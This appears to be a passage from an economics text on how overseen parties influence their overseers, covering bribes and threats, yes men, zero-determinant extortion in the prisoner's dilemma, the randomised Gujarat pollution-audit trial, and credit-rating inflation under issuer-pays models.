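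Most groups that can threaten can also pay. Colombian drug cartels used to ask new judges whether they wanted silver or lead, and Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, took their title from the question. In their model, doing the group a favour costs an official c, which may be a matter of conscience or the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. The official gives in if

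b + p ≥ c

so every unit of threat saves a unit of bribe. The group pays the bribe only when the official accepts and carries out the punishment only when the official refuses. Some officials will always refuse, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them. If they are few, the group rarely has to punish anyone.

Suppose c is 10, nine officials in ten can accept, and a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x²/10 to deliver. The table shows the group's cheapest combination of bribe and punishment, and the smallest favour that would make it worthwhile.

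| Situation | Bribe | Threatened punishment | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bribes and threats | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| The same, with bribes ten times as costly to deliver | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| The same, with punishments ten times as costly to deliver | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

If the group could only use bribes, making them ten times as costly would raise the smallest favour worth pursuing from 10 to 100. If it can also make threats, the same change raises that minimum only from 1 to 1.1, because the group switches to threats. The exact figures depend on the costs assumed, but Dal Bó and colleagues prove the general pattern. Blocking payments from the overseen party to the overseer is therefore much less effective when that party can easily hurt the overseer.

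Threats also affect who takes the job. In the second row, the official ends up 9 worse off than one whom nobody pressures, whether they refuse and are punished or accept a bribe of 1 for a favour that costs them 10. If the salary is 30, the post is worth only 21, and people who could earn more than that elsewhere won't apply. Bribery alone doesn't have this effect in the model, since the bribe just compensates the official for the favour.

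An investigator who traced the payments would find a bribe of 1 and might conclude that the group had little influence. Dal Bó and colleagues offer this as one answer to the economist Gordon Tullock's puzzle that lobbies seem to spend very little compared with what they get.

Violence against a few officials can also influence many others. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC threatened to kidnap or kill 463 mayors unless they resigned. Two months later, 222 had resigned and FARC had killed two mayors.

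Lawsuits and smear campaigns are more common weapons. In Argentina, banks could easily sue the officials who regulated them. During the financial crisis of 2002, the president of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its directors, partly because good candidates were refusing to serve. Congress said no, and Blejer resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces corruption only where the courts are weak, because it protects corrupt officials as well as honest ones.

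This model assumes that the group will carry out its threat, but punishing an official who has already refused costs money and doesn't secure the favour. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (2005), by the same three economists, addresses this problem. A group that deals with a series of officials has a reason to punish the first who refuses, because the others will see it. This works even if officials think there is only a small chance that the group is the kind that always punishes.

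In one of their numerical examples, a group asks ten officials in turn for a favour. The favour costs each official 3, and a punishment would cost the official 1.3 and the group 1. The group would certainly punish any of the first six who refused, so it needs to pay them only 1.7 each. The price then climbs towards 3, because fewer officials remain whom a punishment could influence. All ten accept, so the group never punishes anyone. If the punishment cost an official 5 instead of 1.3, the early officials would do the favour and also pay the group 2 each. In this model, whether the group acts as a lobby or a protection racket depends on how much harm it can do and what doing so costs it.

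Public criticism can also be a threat. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) considers regulators who want to do a good job but also to look competent. A utility company makes it known that it will publicise wrongly harsh decisions and keep quiet about wrongly lenient ones. Regulators who doubt their own judgement then lean towards leniency, because nobody will expose a mistake in that direction.

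Leaver tested this explanation against bribery, using records of American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. If companies were bribing regulators, longer terms of office should make the bribes worth more, so commissions with longer terms should open fewer price reviews when costs fall. If regulators were worried about their reputations and next jobs, longer terms should make them more willing to open reviews. Commissions with longer terms opened more reviews, and an extra year in the term was associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. States don't set terms of office at random, and Leaver's statistical corrections may not remove every difference between states. Still, the result counts against keeping terms short to prevent capture.

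### Buying a committee for three cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that giving a decision to a committee can make it cheaper for an outsider to influence, even though the outsider has to win over several people. Suppose three neighbours jointly own a green and would each lose $10,000 if a developer built on it. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

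The developer offers each of the three neighbours a cent for voting yes, plus full compensation if that neighbour's vote is decisive. Each neighbour therefore gains by voting yes, and all three do. The proposal would have passed even if one of them had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the developer owes only three cents. A single owner would have held out for full compensation.

The trick requires the developer to see how each neighbour voted, so a secret ballot is one defence. But when the members represent other people, secrecy makes it harder for those people to punish a member who betrays them. A binding agreement among the members also works. So does a rival bidder, unless entering the contest costs the rival something. Real committees can usually avoid Dal Bó's worst-case result through rules and loyalties, but somebody has to maintain them.

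### Reporting the boss's opinion back

A subordinate may distort a report even if nobody has asked them to. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms where a worker's pay depends on a supervisor's subjective judgment of the work.

Suppose a manager asks an analyst what a new warehouse will cost. Nobody will know the true figure for years, so the manager judges the analyst's work by comparing it with her own rough estimate. If the analyst has no idea what she thinks, his best guess at her figure is his own honest estimate, and the comparison rewards careful work. But suppose he has heard that she expects $10 million, and his own study points to $14 million. He will now get the best rating by reporting a figure close to $10 million. She takes his agreement as confirmation and becomes more confident in her estimate, though his report gave her no new information.

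The analyst has a reason to echo the manager's opinion even if the manager doesn't want flattery, because the firm needs some way to make the analyst work and can judge that work only against the manager's opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. The firm may also centralise more decisions, since its subordinates' advice is worth less.

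Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports from the worker, so firms don't inevitably have to choose between them. However, the ordinary annual appraisal is far from an optimal contract.

Advisers may also tailor their advice when their pay isn't at issue. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) considers an adviser who ranks the projects as the principal does but places less value on choosing none of them. For instance, a university department may agree with the dean about which candidate is best but care much less about saving the salary. It may then recommend a candidate who looks better on paper, because the dean would reject the one they would both prefer. In the model, this can leave both worse off.

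### Complete control over an opponent's score

The extreme case is an agent that can set the other side's payoff directly. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered that a player can do this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one of the most studied games in the social sciences.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. The players repeat the game indefinitely and care about their average scores.

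Suppose one player, the controller, cooperates with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round, as shown in this table. The controller's move comes first in each outcome, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Previous round | Opponent's score in it | Controller's chance of cooperating next | Change from the controller's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
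| CD | 5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| DC | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| DD | 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so going from certain cooperation to a 0.8 chance of cooperation is a change of −0.2. In every row, the change equals 0.2 × (2 − the opponent's score), so the controller becomes less cooperative when the opponent scores more than 2 and more cooperative when the opponent scores less. But the controller's rate of cooperation has to stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game the changes must average zero, which is possible only if the opponent's score averages 2.

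Two extreme cases confirm this. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the controller's long-run cooperation rate x satisfies x = 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x), so x = 2/3. The opponent scores 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Against an opponent who always defects, x = 0.4x + 0.2(1 − x), so x = 1/4. The opponent scores 5 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which also averages 2.

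Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory or a cleverer strategy won't help the opponent. With these payoffs, a controller can hold the opponent to any average from 1 to 3, but it can't fix its own score. In the example, it averages 3.67 against the opponent who always cooperates and 0.75 against the one who always defects.

The controller fully determines the opponent's score but has no influence over how the opponent behaves. The opponent gets 2 whatever it does, so it has no reason to do what the controller wants, just as Tirole's factory engineer on a fixed salary had no reason to lie. Control over payoffs produces influence only when the payoffs depend on the other party's behaviour. Press and Dyson point out that a controller can create this dependence by slowly changing the target score, for instance by raising it whenever the opponent's last thousand moves have shown some chosen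 pattern.

### Extortion

The controller can also build the condition into the strategy. If it cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after the same four outcomes, its gain above 1 is always three times the opponent's gain above 1. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1. The opponent's best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives it 1.91. The controller then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and gets 3.73.

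A controller could demand a hundred times the opponent's gain, but the opponent would then gain almost nothing by cooperating and might refuse. At the low end, a factor of 1 gives both players the same score. One such strategy is tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Press and Dyson tested extortion by computer against opponents who kept making small changes that raised their own scores. With an extortion factor of 5, every opponent ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson have no general proof that this always happens. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, writes that zero-determinant strategies, which include extortion, turned the old question of how cooperation emerges into one about controlling other agents, since they rely on the opponent's learning and not on its rationality.

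An opponent who realises that the extortioner could change strategy can instead defect, accept a score of 1 for a while and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum, which works only if the other side prefers a bad deal to none. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing only hurts the opponent.

### Whether people put up with it

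Extortion does badly when everyone tries it. Two extortioners who meet end up with 1 each, while a player who always cooperates gets 1.91 from the extortioner described above. Cooperators can therefore spread through a population of extortioners. The extortioners might do better if they could recognise one another, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because their opponents would evolve to counter it. Extortion is more likely to succeed if the extortioner adapts more slowly than its victims.

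People also refuse extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them it was a program. Some programs were extortionate. Others were generous, meaning that they also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to outscore the student. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses the data and gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, so this was the same game at ten cents a point.

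The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and in 68 per cent against generous ones. The most extortionate program, which used a factor of 3, would have earned about 37 cents a round against a student who always cooperated. It earned 19 cents, while the most generous program earned 24. When students cooperated less, a strongly extortionate program lost about 2.6 cents for each cent they gave up.

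Hilbe and colleagues think that students were deliberately punishing unfairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their choices. But part of the gap may have arisen because the extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after a round in which both sides had defected. A student who simply copied the program's last move would have got stuck in mutual defection, whereas the generous programs offered a way out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, so people's resistance to extortion evidently depends on the circumstances.

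Later experiments suggest which circumstances matter. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played one another, and those who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players. The extortioners earned more overall only when a €10 bonus for competitive success was added. Their partners defected in protest, giving up some of their own earnings, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). In the other games, cooperation broke down.

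Extortion was also profitable when one player could replace a partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players with that power behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 per cent. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, whereas both sides averaged 22.1 in groups where the powerful player didn't extort. The players chose whether to extort, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But the partners of extortioners cooperated at least as often as the partners of fair players, unlike the students who fought back against a program that couldn't replace them.

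## Experiments that changed how auditors and inspectors are paid

In the last of those games, players who could replace their partners got away with extortion. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat long had similar power over their pollution auditors. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire another the next year. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator and a team of economists randomly selected about half of a large group of factories and took that power away from them. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened over the next two years.

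### A market in clean reports

The audits began after farmers sued the Indian state of Gujarat in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development projects, including this one.) The High Court then ordered the most polluting kinds of plant to send an annual audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons and measures what comes out of its pipes and chimneys.

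The court foresaw a conflict of interest and set strict rules. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, or roughly $850. Plants that hired their own auditors paid 24,000 on average, and people on both sides of the market told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, their report to 3ie, that many of the auditors with the best reputations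 had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

The board thought the audit reports were false and barely read them. The factories then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board wasn't reading the reports.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. The 240 control plants carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers made three changes in 2009 and a fourth in 2010.

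The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. They also sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Such an independent repeat of a sample of an overseer's measurements is called a back-check. The colleges never audited plants of this size, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients.

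An auditor who cheats routinely is likely to face a back-check, even if the chance on each visit is only 20 per cent. Suppose an auditor invents the readings for five plants on all three visits to each. If the chance of a back-check is independent across visits, the probability that none of the 15 visits is back-checked is 0.8^15, or under 4 per cent.

In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Unlike Broward County's fees, this contract would lower an auditor's pay for inventing violations as well as for hiding them.

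### What the auditors reported

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants under both systems.

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, but 59 per cent were over it in the back-checks. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

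The back-checks did not bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Apparently, it cost less to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a plant that would have passed easily.

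| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Assigned auditor, pooled pay and back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, by back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The third row measures false compliance across eight water and air pollutants. In the control group, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of readings complied, while back-checks found that about 56 per cent did. The new system removed about 80 per cent of that gap. The last row puts all the pollutants on one scale using the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Some false reporting continued, as the first two rows show for particulates.

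Auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers didn't, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the audit and turn them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then report less pollution than the back-check found. That may account for part of the gap in the control group, but it wouldn't explain the cluster of readings just below the limit or the audits that cost less than the laboratory work. Duflo and colleagues think that plants facing honest auditors had more reason to do this, in which case the trial understates the improvement.

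### The same auditor under two systems

Auditors had to volunteer for the new scheme, and more volunteered than it needed. If the more honest firms were more likely to sign up, the better reports might have been due mostly to better auditors rather than to the new rules.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of the 42 in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants where the researchers had sent them than at plants that had hired them. Among all auditors, the difference was 15 points. Back-checks found the treated plants slightly cleaner, if anything, so higher pollution doesn't explain the difference.

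This comparison also rules out some other explanations. If extra income had made a firm more careful, or if its staff had behaved better because they knew researchers were watching, its work for the control plants should have improved too.

It is well established that the same firms reported more pollution under the new rules, but how much more accurate their reports became is less certain, because the researchers had back-checks from control plants for only one season. Within the same firm, the understatement shrank by 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could be zero.

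### Which change did the work

Every treated plant got all four changes, so the trial can't separate their effects. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, which would have been too small to learn much from.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would have little effect, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the audit, an assigned auditor would have to skip some of the work.

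According to the study's figures, doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping the measurements. In the first year, auditors received 45,000 whether or not they did the measurements, so one who made up the numbers came out 26,000 ahead. Even in the second year, an honest auditor in the top half kept 26,500 after that expense, while a cheat in the bottom quarter kept 35,000. Yet reported pollution was higher at the treated plants from the first season.

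The fee for a single audit therefore can't explain why the auditors reported honestly. They may have feared that the board would strike them off or that the researchers would not rehire them the next year, and those fears depended on the back-checks. Some may have preferred to do the job properly once they were paid enough. Tirole's flat wage removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't motivate an overseer to climb a chimney and take samples.

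There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at treated plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. The jump was 0.26 standard deviations above the trend, and the control group had no similar jump. But the researchers didn't randomise this change, and other changes at the same time could also have contributed to the jump. They had used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked, so auditors got feedback at the same time as the new pay. The number of firms in the scheme also rose from 18 to 27.

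Back-checks may have had an effect even without the other changes. When the colleges began visiting control plants, audit firms whose work they had recently checked became more accurate there, even though the client still chose and paid the auditor. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, a regulator who can't change who pays the auditor could still get more accurate audits by repeating some of the measurements.

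### Cleaner plants and the cost of the scheme

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the measured difference came from a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that those readings were real.

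The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than 10 per cent of the board's responses when its own inspectors found a reading below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 per cent when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

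A second experiment with the same regulator tested more frequent inspections. Duflo and colleagues used retired board staff to increase inspections at 481 plants from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. The board sent these plants over twice as many citations but imposed hardly any more of the penalties that cost money. Pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which could have been chance. That is half the estimated effect of the audit reform, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the audit reform did more.

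Proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year, and back-checks added $180. The economists valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,300 per plant, based on what China and Colombia charge factories for the same pollutants. But over 60 per cent of that value comes from particulates in the air, and the trial found no clear fall in air pollution overall. In their report to 3ie, the economists acknowledge they can't rule out a net benefit of zero.

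Research grants funded the pool during the trial. For a permanent scheme, the economists proposed that the board charge the plants and treat failure to pay as an offence.

### Gujarat after the trial

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's permission, which took until 2015. J-PAL, the research centre through which the economists ran the trial, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software has since matched auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's staff can choose who audits which plant. The plants pay a fixed price. According to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), the board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020.

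The back-checks had not begun by 2019. Officials read the audit reports at their desks instead of sending colleges to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". Nobody gave 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that established auditors may have resisted.

Leaving out back-checks was a serious omission because an assigned auditor can still save money by skipping the visit, and a side payment from the plant is safer for both parties when nobody will repeat the measurement.

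India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes data that didn't match the board's own inspections. Only six reports calculated the unit's total emissions, and five of those got the total wrong. The board hadn't raised the missing figures with the auditors. The state replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not totals, which is a fair answer to part of the criticism.

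The review suggests that nobody was testing the reports very hard. The board had lost 223 posts in 2018. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of permits it had issued under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. The review doesn't show that the reform failed, because it included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the trial, and because a mismatch doesn't reveal whether the auditor or the inspector was wrong.

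The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued an order offering medium-risk factories an exemption from routine inspections if they submitted an audit. The board would choose the auditor at random and pay the fee. However, 3ie found that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied Gujarat's scheme, had changed its system by 2019.

In August 2025, the national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued audit rules that require random assignment and forbid auditors to accept gifts from the plants they audit or to check their own earlier work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. If regulators come to rely on those audits, the owner will have the same leverage over auditors that plants in Gujarat had before the trial.

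In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Debadityo Sinha of the think tank Vidhi Legal warned that the agency that certifies and monitors the auditors could give in to pressure from industry or government. The state boards are also short of staff to act on the auditors' findings, with 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant in March 2025.

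The trial had an unusually willing regulator. Hardik Shah, a senior official at the Gujarat board, helped run it and championed the reform until 2015. A captured regulator would have had strong reason to refuse. The results therefore show what pooled pay, assignment and checking can do when the regulator wants honest reports, but not how to create such a regulator.

### Bias the auditor doesn't notice

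An auditor may also favour a client without meaning to. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing an auditor's pay might do little, because the auditor would still sincerely see what the client hoped for. In Gujarat, though, the same audit firms reported quite differently in the same season depending on which rules applied to the plant.

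The trial is a weak test of Bazerman's idea. An auditor who writes down 140 for a chimney that nobody has measured knows the number is invented, so the trial mostly shows that new rules can reduce deliberate fabrication. Random assignment also sent auditors to plants they had no ties to. This may have removed the involvement that Bazerman blames along with the financial pressure, and the trial can't separate their effects. The remaining false reports could be due to unconscious bias, bribes or skipped visits.

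Unconscious bias can affect an audit far more when the auditor must exercise judgement. Suppose a company's unsold stock could reasonably be valued at anything from 8 million to 12 million, and the company prefers 12 million. If one auditor values it at 11 million and another at 10 million, nobody could call the first auditor dishonest or even mistaken.

A bias would show over many cases, though. Suppose honest valuations typically differ from the true value by 1 million in either direction, and the first auditor has a bias of half a million in the client's favour. In one comparison with an unbiased colleague, chance differences of about 1.4 million would hide the bias. Averaged over 50 comparisons, the chance difference shrinks to about 0.2 million, and the bias of 0.5 million stands out. The accuracy score in Gujarat averaged differences in much the same way, so errors in opposite directions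 cancelled out and a consistent bias remained. The score would reveal a bias even if the auditor was unaware of it.

Back-checking works only if the back-checker doesn't share the auditor's bias. An engineering college can measure a chimney's emissions with its own instrument. But a second accountant who has the same training as the first, and hopes to work for the same sort of client, may have the same bias. The economists warned that even in Gujarat, the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

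Complex audits also make frequent reassignment expensive, because a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might therefore stay with a client for several years at a time. That would save money but also give auditors time to become involved with their clients in the way that worried Bazerman.

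## Records: raters, auditors, inspectors and directors paid by those they check

In Gujarat, researchers chose at random which plants kept control over their auditors. Nobody has run a similar experiment on credit rating agencies, car inspectors or company directors, so researchers have to look for bias in existing records. Simply comparing companies that pay for ratings with those that don't isn't enough, since the paying companies might score better because sound companies are more eager to be rated.

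To test whether an overseer's judgements depend on who pays it, researchers have compared how two overseers paid by different parties judged the same bond, and how an overseer's judgements changed when a different party began paying it. Where the payer never changes, they can still check whether the overseer is more lenient with clients who have more at stake or could more easily leave.

### The same bonds under two payment models

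A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale whose highest grade is AAA. Investors rely on ratings, and they used to pay for them. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

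Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

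A change in the economy can't easily explain why S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's, because it should have moved Moody's ratings too. The rise also occurred only where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had weaker credit, and so had more to gain from a generous rating. A harder explanation to dismiss is that issuers may tell an agency more when they pay it, so the higher ratings could simply be better informed. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, unless issuers pass on only the good news.

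*The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation* (Günter Strobl and Han Xia, 2012) compares S&P's ratings of companies with those of Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating when a company had a lot of short-term debt, and so would soon issue new bonds that needed rating. The same was true when the company had a new chief executive or finance chief, or had given S&P little of its past business. In all these cases S&P had more business to win or lose.

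But the average difference between agencies depends on much more than who pays. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, while Egan-Jones charges investors. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Strobl and Xia's finding can still hold, because they looked at where S&P was generous, not at whether it was generous overall. But Qin and Zhou's results make it hard to argue that a regulator could fix ratings just by making investors pay.

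Investors may also want flattering ratings. An insurer needs less capital to back a highly rated bond, so it wants bonds with both a high yield and a good rating. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes evidence that Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned the agency over its application for official recognition. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Egan-Jones had falsely said it didn't know whether its subscribers owned particular securities or were betting against them.

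Investor payment is also hard to sustain, partly because investors can use ratings that others have paid for. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) shows in a model that this free-riding helps keep investor-paid ratings from taking over the market.

### What a downgrade costs the client

Some corporate loan contracts link the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating, so anyone can look up how much money the rating agency's client has at stake. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) describes a $2.25 billion credit line that Walt Disney took out in 2005. Disney's interest rate would stay the same if its rating fell from A+ to A, but if the rating fell one step further, to A−, Disney would pay up to $225,000 more a year.

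Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when a downgrade would cost it more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost cut the chance of a downgrade in a three-month period by 0.67 percentage points, about a quarter of the average chance of around 2.6 per cent. The agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating decided the company's interest rate, particularly if the company looked like a profitable client.

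Companies that expect to do well might be more willing to accept steep penalties for a downgrade. Herpfer and Maturana therefore followed the same loan over time, as the borrower's rating moved between points on the scale where the next downgrade carried a small or a large penalty. The pattern remained, and it also held among companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, bad news they could hardly have hidden from their raters.

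Some investors recognized that ratings could be inflated. Banks initially charged a higher rate on loans where a downgrade would be expensive, but they were also more likely to sell those loans, and sold them faster. Much of the extra yield disappeared within a year, so the funds that bought the loans were not paid enough for the risk of an inflated rating.

### One agency, two answers

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that a bank sells to investors in slices. The AAA slice gets paid first, so it is safe unless a great many of the debts default together. Its rating therefore depends heavily on default correlation, the tendency of the debts to default at the same time. If the rating agency assumes too little correlation, the AAA slice can look much safer than it is.

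Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the judgements of two departments at one of the three leading agencies. The ratings department dealt with the banks and assigned the original ratings, and the surveillance department monitored the CDOs afterwards. Both used the same model, but the surveillance staff did not have to win deals.

The sample contained 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 whose first surveillance report came within 180 days of the rating. On average, surveillance staff estimated the correlation to be 15 per cent higher. They also judged the debts in the pool to be at least a notch worse in 37 per cent of CDOs and at least a notch better in 10 per cent.

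The gap was still there when the pool had been nearly complete from the start, so changes in the pool between the two reports do not fully explain it. The mortgage collapse does not fully explain it either, because the differences were also large before 2007. Later downgrades suggest that the surveillance staff were more accurate. For each unit by which their correlation measure exceeded the original, the odds of a heavier downgrade roughly doubled. The average difference was only 0.12 units, though, which raises the odds by about 9 per cent.

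More damning, the agency appears to have ignored the honest second opinion it had paid for. Griffin and Tang estimate that, under the surveillance figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for AAA. The agency had not downgraded those slices by the time of the first surveillance report.

Ratings staff could also be generous by departing from their models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a top agency often made the AAA slice bigger than its main model allowed. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

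Issuers can also inflate ratings even when every agency is honest, by publishing only the highest one they receive. Economists call this rating shopping. Suppose two agencies each have an even chance of rating a bond one notch too high or one notch too low. If the issuer publishes only the higher rating, the published rating will be too high three times out of four, and half a notch too high on average.

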